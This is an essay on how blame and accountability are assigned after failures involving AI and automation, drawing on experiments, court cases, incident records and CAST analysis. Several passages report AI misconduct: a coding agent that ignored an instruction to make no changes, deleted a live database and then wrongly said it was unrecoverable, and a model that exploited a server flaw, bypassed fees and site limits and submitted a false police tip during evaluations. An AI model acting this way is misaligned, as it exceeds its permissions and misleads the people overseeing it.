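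In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and it decided by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI system as more of a cause (80) than the user (42). The next two experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who made the decisions and then swapped the roles. The table shows the average blame, and its last column shows the gap divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual gaps.

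| Story | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells person to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose to commit the crime, but they judged a person more harshly than an AI system for the same conduct. A person who decided to hack the bank after a vague request scored 94, while an AI system that did the same scored 74. A person who made the vague request scored 50, and an AI system that made it scored 26. None of the stories paired two people, so the results don't show whether people blame a user more for working with an AI system than with a colleague.

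The fourth experiment added the system's developer. In one story, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the malicious user 88 for blame, the developer 78 and the AI system 49. In the other story, the developer had skipped proper security tests and the AI system chose to hack the bank by itself. Participants gave the user 36 for blame, compared with 50 in the earlier version without a developer, even though the new story added that he had gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised. Blame on the AI system hardly changed.

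This finding counts against a simple version of Elish's theory, in which the operator shields the manufacturer from blame, because people blame the developer heavily when they hear what it did wrong. The finding fits her account of news coverage better, since the first reports of an accident often say a lot about the operator and little about the design. The bank robbery stories also differ greatly from an ordinary workplace mistake, because in each one somebody intended to steal or chose theft as the means.

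### Where the machine's blame goes

An AI system can't be a defendant or pay compensation, so jurors who think one was partly at fault must assign its share of the fault to someone else or leave it out. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each participant read two of four stories, which involved a scam with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. For each story, they divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company behind it).

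Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Jurors blamed it in 37 and 40 per cent of answers for the two stories in which the deployer had also contributed to the harm, compared with 10 and 16 per cent for the others. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

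Three jurors who had given identical answers about the manuscript revised them in three ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A's revision | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B's revision | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C's revision | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI system's whole share of the blame to the deployer. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C gave more to the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI system's share ends up with the victim or the user. If the deployer ought to take that whole share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent). If a proportional increase is acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent).

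Which figure is better depends on why a juror blamed the AI system. One gave it 20 per cent but said it was "up to the deployer to teach it that", which suggests that its share should go to the deployer. A juror who had a careless instruction in mind could fairly move the share to the user. Some jurors may also have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice, and the experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI system still on the list.

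Under two American legal doctrines, a small change in someone's share of the fault can greatly change how much money they receive or pay. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing, while the milder rule of comparative negligence only reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault. *Joint and several liability* would let the owner of the broken bottle recover the full price from Suzy alone, while proportionate liability makes each defendant pay only their own share.

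Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and the user has no money. Under comparative negligence and proportionate liability, the author would collect $55,000 from the deployer on Juror A's figures but only $30,000 on Juror C's. Joint and several liability would raise these amounts to $90,000 and $75,000. Under contributory negligence, the author would get nothing on either juror's figures. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That rule would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, as it did partly or entirely in 40 of the 97 answers.

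The experiment also tested whether jurors would change their findings to help a victim. In the last round, two-thirds of them learned about a doctrine with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence, and saw what their figures would mean in dollars. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only about doctrines without one. Pooling all the doctrines, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a cut-off made a finding on the victim's side 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The jurors answered individually online, whereas a real jury would hear witnesses and argue about the figures.

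### Overseers with one option

Faas and colleagues asked the people doing the work how responsible they felt. In their preregistered experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose how to respond. An AI system left six, four, two or one of the six possible actions available. The available actions always included the right one until the last video, when every action led to a crash.

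People with only one option felt much less responsible for the crash than people with more, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. The number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in participants' ranked answers about their own responsibility, by a standard conversion of the published test statistic. Going from six options to four or two made no significant difference. Everyone could also reject all the options, but people did this in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, so it doesn't seem to have felt like a real choice.

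Overseers who had only one option felt less responsible, but ratings of the developer's responsibility were the same in every group. An employer who reduces a job to pressing one button may therefore end up with a team in which people feel less responsible and nobody else is seen as more responsible. Decisions were more accurate only with one option, so the safest interface was also the one that weakened the overseers' sense of responsibility.

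Having two options was enough to restore participants' sense of responsibility. A pharmacist who can approve or refuse a draft would therefore probably feel responsible, even if a quota made refusing impractical. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by adding choices that change nothing. Their experiment used an imaginary drone and mostly inexperienced participants, and they didn't ask about the overseer's employer.

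### Answering for a decision someone else made

People may also demand an explanation from a worker who they don't think caused the problem. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in health care, finance and management at their US workplaces. The five finance workers told customers whether an automated system had approved their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said.

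The system gave loan officers little they could pass on to applicants. One officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and could only say sorry. Others had seen applicants whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system hadn't accounted for these circumstances, but they had few ways to record an exception or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still have to answer for a decision after the authority to make it has shifted to an AI system.

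In management, disagreeing with the AI system required an explanation. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." If the findings of the lending experiments hold in such workplaces, the director would have to justify overriding the system, but would also be held more responsible for following it when it was wrong.

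Sixteen interviews can show that this position exists but not how common it is. Lee and colleagues interviewed the workers but not their customers, who may have asked the banker for reasons while blaming the bank.

### Why the findings pull apart

In lending experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues found that having an AI partner rather than a human one increased a person's responsibility. Most of Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI system more than its user when the system chose to hack a bank. These findings don't conflict, because the first compares people who had different partners, while the second compares a person with an AI system. In the first lending experiment, participants with an AI partner put their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those with a human partner. Both ratings were below the middle of the scale.

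Another difference is that the lending stories left it unclear who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on general beliefs about people and machines, while the bank stories specified who had decided what. Earlier research is similarly mixed. In Carro and Lagnado's review, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers in two studies, blamed people and AI systems about equally in health care, and blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision.

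Much of this evidence fits the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have been free to choose. That would explain why an AI system that follows orders gets less blame, why one that picks a crime by itself gets more, and why overseers with only one option feel less responsible. It doesn't explain why participants blamed an AI system that chose both its goal and its method no more than one that chose only its method. No single experiment has varied the freedom of both the person and the machine while also including a human partner for comparison.

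The clinic's AI system multiplied a weight by a dose, so few people would see it as having made a choice. On this evidence, people would probably blame the pharmacist unless they knew about the quota. None of the experiments included an employer who set the working conditions, so they can't show how much of the blame would move to the hospital's managers if people did know.

### Blame and desert

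The blame people assign can depend on things unrelated to what a person did. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment, the user again asked for money and the AI system again chose to hack the bank, but the story described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had made the same request with the same knowledge. The number of parts mentioned in the story can't change how much blame he deserves.

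One of Nguyen's jurors raised the deployer's share of the fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51 per cent after learning that a defendant with 51 per cent might have to pay for everything. The facts of the case hadn't changed. The juror explained the increase by assuming that the deployer had given assurances about data safety, which the story didn't mention.

Even a consistent pattern of blame needs a separate argument to show that it is unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues think participants should have split responsibility evenly, since the story gave no reason to blame either member. But the story didn't describe what either member had known or controlled, so it doesn't support any particular split. People who take more responsibility when their partner is a machine may have noticed that no other person on the team can share it. They would be mistaken only if they lacked the control or knowledge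 that responsibility requires, or if someone outside the team, such as a manager, deserved the blame.

Even Strawson's followers require a reaction to be fitting, and an average score on a scale doesn't show that it is. The overseers with one option were probably right to feel less responsible, because they had almost no control. That lack of control would excuse them even if they felt terrible about the crash.

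## Who answered for the failures on record?

After a real failure, people can lose their jobs or stand trial, which doesn't happen in the blame experiments. Prosecutors, juries, judges and employers decide who bears the consequences, often years later and for different purposes. In one of the most thoroughly documented cases, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

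### The Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in modified Volvo cars. The software drove, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9.58 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor log, its cameras and Vasquez's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence of events.

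| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, again outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | |
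| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle directly in the car's path and starts a one-second pause | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour | |

No sensor failed, and the software tracked Herzberg until the crash, but it never detected that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and a single position doesn't show which way something is moving. When a classification lasted long enough for a prediction, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle that would continue along its own lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

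The one-second pause was also a design choice. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the car would not brake hard to soften the impact. The design therefore relied on Vasquez to prevent the collision, but didn't alert her until a fifth of a second before impact.

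### What the operator could see

Vasquez could see the road, but the tablet next to her showed only the route and the car's progress along it, not the software's changing classifications. The car had detected something ahead for more than five seconds, and none of that information reached her, although she was supposed to act on it.

She wasn't looking at the road either. Her phone was at the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she looked down for nearly 11 minutes, or 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log shows that she hadn't touched it. During the five seconds of her last downward glance, the car covered more than 300 feet.

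The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was about 350 feet away when the software first detected Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view. By a rough calculation, a driver at that speed who took a second and a half to react would have needed about 170 feet to stop.

The evidence on visibility is less certain. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 miles per hour could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet, but the driver knew to look for one. In the car's own video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, which would have left time to slow down but not to stop. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility there considerably better than in the video.

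Vasquez was in a position to see the hazard and, as a human, could recognize a woman with a bicycle. She also knew that people cross away from crosswalks, because Uber's training covered this and its operators met such pedestrians routinely. She lacked only attention, the remaining condition for detection. The software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so the team depended entirely on her attention.

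### The safeguards Uber removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator, with a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test cars. Like the clinic's quota, this staffing decision gave one person more to attend to.

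The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at the top of the speed range for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. But the incompatibility could be fixed. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, agreed priorities for the brakes with Volvo, and kept Volvo's system on during tests.

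Uber's third safeguard was a camera in each car that filmed the operator. Managers were supposed to check the recordings but did so infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

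Those 18 cases matter for the knowledge condition because Uber knew that its operators did this kind of thing, even though it could not have known that Vasquez would look at her phone that night. The NTSB calls long periods of distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works.

### The findings and the prosecution

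The NTSB gave the "probable cause" as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber's testing group had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests. Companies that tested with a person in the car did not have to apply to the state or show it a safety plan.

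The NTSB separates a cause from contributing factors by convention, and the evidence about causes doesn't require that split. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, Vasquez's inattention and the disabled Volvo brakes would each score the maximum of 1 if either an attentive operator or Volvo's system alone would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars its reports from civil claims for damages.

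The courts examined Uber's role much less. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no jury heard a claim from them. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, the official investigation documented the organisational causes extensively, but they got little attention in the public and judicial response.

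Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The operators Elish describes had little power to prevent the failures, whereas Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she had a real share of the fault. Elish's account better fits what happened to everyone else. The managers who removed the second operator, the engineers who designed a silent pause and the state that asked for no safety plan all answered questions from investigators, but none faced a court.

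Uber did face other consequences. It stopped testing the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It brought back the second operator, added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a safety department. It also removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

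### Benavides v. Tesla

A year after the Tempe crash, another driver looked away from the road and crashed, and a jury later put a third of the blame on the car's manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

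Like Vasquez, McGee did not meet the detection condition. The road was in front of him and he knew how to drive, but he wasn't looking. He settled with the victims before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, which left Tesla as the defendant. Tesla argued that it shouldn't be held responsible for a distracted driver. In August 2025, the jury decided that the way Tesla had designed and released Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible. It put 33 per cent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee.

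The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for the crash, so its share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and don't depend on its share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly six times its share of the victims' losses. Anyone who judges Tesla's part in the crash by the size of the award will overestimate it.

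The award could still be overturned or reduced. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to the business group's case page, *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber objects to a rule that would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is based on the $42.6 million in compensation, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

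The two crashes involved similar human errors but had very different outcomes for the companies, partly because of the kind of case. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. The Miami jury also heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's design, whereas Uber settled, so no jury considered what its managers had done. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment also blamed the developer heavily once they read about its carelessness.

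### Invented citations

Lawyers who file court documents citing cases that an AI system made up have less excuse than Vasquez or McGee, because they don't have to react within seconds and can look up a case before they file.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and got six court decisions that didn't exist. Another lawyer signed the brief without reading the decisions. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. This check relied on the same source as the error, as the nurses' check did in the alteplase report. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He made clear that they would have been much better off if they had admitted the problem when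 the airline raised it, instead of standing by the citations.

Judges have since disagreed about whom to hold accountable when several lawyers handle the same brief. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put its false citations into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked them. The court-appointed official who caught the error ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but chose not to punish any individual. Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, including the head of their practice group, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish their firm, which she found had taken reasonable precautions.

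These decisions are compatible if courts are asking who could have arranged a check. In *Lacey*, the work passed between two firms, and neither made sure anyone would verify it. In *Johnson*, the firm had a policy on AI, but its lawyers ignored it. The lawyers who signed still had a duty to check, whatever their firms had arranged.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 decisions. Many involved people representing themselves, and some judges only issued a warning, so the total isn't a count of careless lawyers or of punishments. The database also leaves out false citations that no judge or opponent noticed.

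### The deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary language. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

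Lemkin knew what the agent was supposed to do and was watching its work closely, but he could not stop the deletion in time. The coupling was so tight that the deletion took effect as soon as the agent ran the command, and nothing required his approval first. He did catch the agent's second error, because he could test for himself whether the data was recoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and said that such a deletion should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It would also add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing anything.

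Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a machine's "decision" to delete a live system comes from the permissions, training and deployment that people chose, and that calling the system autonomous hides those choices. The Replit case supports them, and it also shows why it matters which people made the choices. Lemkin had given an instruction not to make changes, but Replit had built a product in which the agent could ignore it. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, whereas a missing permission stops the agent either way. Masad's changes limited what the agent was able to do.

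### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of those pages had a form for witnesses, which the model filled in to suggest that it might have information about a killing listed on the site.

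The tip went unnoticed for 81 days. The police learned of it when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. The spam label had prevented any harm, but it had also made it unlikely that anyone would read the tip and ask where it came from, and an unexplained error can easily happen again, as on the navigators' bridge.

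Anthropic and the police each had access to a record of the tip for those 81 days, but neither had a reason to look at that entry. The police had the better perspective, because a detective would recognize that the form concerned a real family, while a program that generates example tasks processes it as one more page to complete. But the police didn't know that an AI company was testing a model on their site.

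Anthropic answered for the tip as a company. It was both the developer and the deployer, so there was no separate operator to take the blame. Two days after notifying the police, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real sites, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal effect in the real world. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

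Police took the matter more seriously, calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and telling Fortune that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Minimal impact is a fair description of one tip that went to a spam folder, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic took a reasonable risk. A company that lets a model act on random live pages can predict that some of them will contain forms whose submissions real people read, even if it can't predict that the model will reach a murder inquiry.

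Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing access is a more certain safeguard than changing the training, just as withholding a permission is safer than giving an instruction. But it doesn't cover other work in which staff let the model use the web.

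### The cases compared

| Failure | Detection conditions met | Condition missing, and why | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash, 2018 | Operator had access to the road, knowledge and perspective | Attention: her phone, and Uber's removal of the second operator | Operator convicted of endangerment; Uber settled with the family and halted tests |
| Key Largo crash, 2019 | Driver had access, knowledge and perspective | Attention: a dropped phone, and a design that the jury found had helped to make this possible | Driver settled; Tesla owes $243 million unless its appeal succeeds |
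| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Lawyers had access to legal databases and time to check | Knowledge: they trusted the chatbot to confirm its own answer | Two lawyers and their firm, $5,000 |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | User had knowledge, attention and perspective | Access: the command ran before he could see it | User lost time; Replit apologised and changed its product |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | Anthropic and the police each had access to a record | Attention: neither had reason to read the entry | Anthropic disclosed the tip, changed its training and restricted its tests |

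In the cases where one person sat or signed at the end of the process, that person faced a court or had to settle, and in the others the company answered for the failure. These five cases are among the best known of their kind and three of them reached the courts, so they can't show how often operators carry the blame. Finding that out would require a collection of failures chosen regardless of how well known they are.

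### What the incident collections hold

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, is the best-known collection of this kind. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. By mid-2025 the database had more than 1,100 incidents. Each entry names the alleged developer and deployer and the people allegedly harmed. The editors rely on published reports and don't investigate, so these remain allegations.

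An entry on Tempe would therefore list Uber in two of these roles and Herzberg in the third. The entry would have no standard place for the operator, or for the decision to put one person in the car instead of two, so a reader would have to find those in the attached news stories, if the journalists mentioned them. The format suits someone who wants to know which companies' products appear in reports of harm, but it is much less useful for an accountability inquiry, which also needs information about the people who reviewed the AI system's work and the conditions they worked under.

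The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that depends less on people. Software scans news articles and labels each event an incident if it has caused harm or a hazard if it could. One entry from April 2026, OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers research in which a model resorted to blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations. According to the AI-generated summary, no real-world harm occurred, and a notice warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the OECD's official views. This hazard belongs in a monitor of risks, but anyone who counted every entry as an accident would be counting a laboratory finding together with events that killed people.

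Both collections include only failures that became public, so the Philadelphia tip could not have entered either before October 2026, although the failure happened in July. Anthropic's report also leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about the murder site because the police confirmed it. Companies that look harder for failures and publish what they find will appear in these lists more often than companies that do neither.

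Changes in the totals are just as hard to interpret. If a database held twice as many false-citation cases this year as last, lawyers might have become more careless, more of them might be using AI, or judges might have started checking citations. Nobody records how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and filed without error, so no one can calculate an error rate. Failures can also be missing from the record for legal reasons, such as when a company settles and the parties agree not to discuss the case.

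Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by citing the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC as evidence that certain kinds of harm occur, from voice-cloning scams to bad medical advice. A single well-documented entry is enough to establish that.

The collections also omit nearly everything that team research studies. The errors that the X-ray team corrected would not count as incidents, so a researcher with only an incident database would learn nothing about the checks that stopped them. A check that works perfectly never appears in a list of failures, so removing a check because it is missing from the list would be a serious mistake.

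### Reports of near misses

For half a century, aviation has collected reports of errors that people caught in time. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

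The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and close calls. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can discipline the people who report, while NASA cannot. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

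Pilots' reports to NASA can include details that incident databases lack, such as the misheard number, the distraction and the colleague who noticed, so a reader can often see which detection conditions were present. Like those databases, the reports don't give rates. Reporting is voluntary, people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, and NASA warns against using the numbers to estimate how common an event is. Because NASA removes the names, nobody can use the database to hold a particular pilot or airline accountable.

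Uber had parts of a similar system before the Tempe crash. Its operators used a tablet to log unusual behaviour by the software, and Vasquez recorded one such event about 19 minutes before the collision. Uber also encouraged operators to report their own violations and their colleagues'. But under its rules, phone use at the wheel led to dismissal, and it had already dismissed nine people for it. An operator who noticed she was looking at her phone for too long, and wondered whether one person could stay alert on the same loop night after night, would have risked her job by reporting it.

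## How should accountability be assigned after a failure?

People want different things from an inquiry into a failure. A hospital's safety staff want to prevent the next overdose. The patient's family want someone to explain what happened and admit any fault, and the patient needs money for treatment and lost earnings. One verdict can't meet all these needs. If the inquiry just blames the pharmacist for approving 154 milligrams, nobody learns how the wrong weight got through, the managers explain nothing, and the patient has a claim against someone who probably can't pay.

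### Learning what went wrong

Investigators who want to prevent a repeat need to know why each person's actions made sense at the time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) for this purpose. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* treats safety as a matter of control by people, programs or organisations. A pharmacist controls whether a dose goes ahead, and a manager controls how long the pharmacist has to decide. Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, called a process model, and needs feedback to keep it accurate. Accidents often happen because the picture is wrong, as when an operator believes the pressure in a tank is safe when it isn't.

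A controller can go wrong by taking a dangerous action, failing to take a necessary one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too soon or too late. In the clinic, the pharmacist took a dangerous action by approving the dose, and nobody took the necessary step of checking the recorded weight against the patient.

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, applied the method to a health system that used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers wanted to predict medical need but trained the model on insurance claims, so it predicted cost instead. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their past claims understate how ill they are. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. The table sets out the five steps for that case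 and for the clinic.

| Step | Extra-care programme | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Name the loss and the rule that should have prevented it | High-risk patients missed extra care; the system must enrol them | A patient received an overdose; every dose needs a correct weight |
| Draw who controls what, and what feedback they get | Engineers train the model, administrators approve it, and the model enrols patients or refers them to doctors | The vendor builds the system, managers set the quota and choose the screens, the pharmacist approves and the nurse gives the dose |
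| Ask what each controller did and why it seemed right | Engineers used cost because they had no better measure and knew little about the medical context | The pharmacist approved a dose that matched the recorded weight |
| Look for flaws in the whole arrangement | Nobody received feedback on how the model's choices worked out | Nobody could compare the weight with the patient |
| Recommend changes | Predict the number of chronic illnesses instead, and publish results by group | Show earlier weights to the pharmacist and the recorded weight to the nurse |

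Walsh and Schulker also considered letting doctors make the decision with the model's advice. They concluded that this would help only if the doctors didn't share the model's bias, which is the problem of correlated checks again.

CAST differs from a search for a "root cause". Leveson objects that in such a search, investigators work backwards through events until they reach something they are willing to call the cause. They often stop at the operator, because it is hard to trace a cause back "through" a human.

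In 2014, a reactor exploded at a Shell chemical plant in the Netherlands during a restart. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that in hindsight the operators seem largely responsible, since they added heat when the reactor was already too hot and didn't respond to alarms. But nobody had trained them to start up the plant, they expected alarms during a restart, and they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. The plant's designers shared their belief that the catalyst couldn't react with the liquid in the reactor, so replacing the operators would have left that belief in place. Tests had once supported it, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

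Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have tried CAST on two real events. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* that most of the staff's findings, including the reasons for people's unsafe actions, were missing from the official investigations. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a CAST expert guided the staff and the trial didn't test whether acting on the extra findings would prevent accidents.

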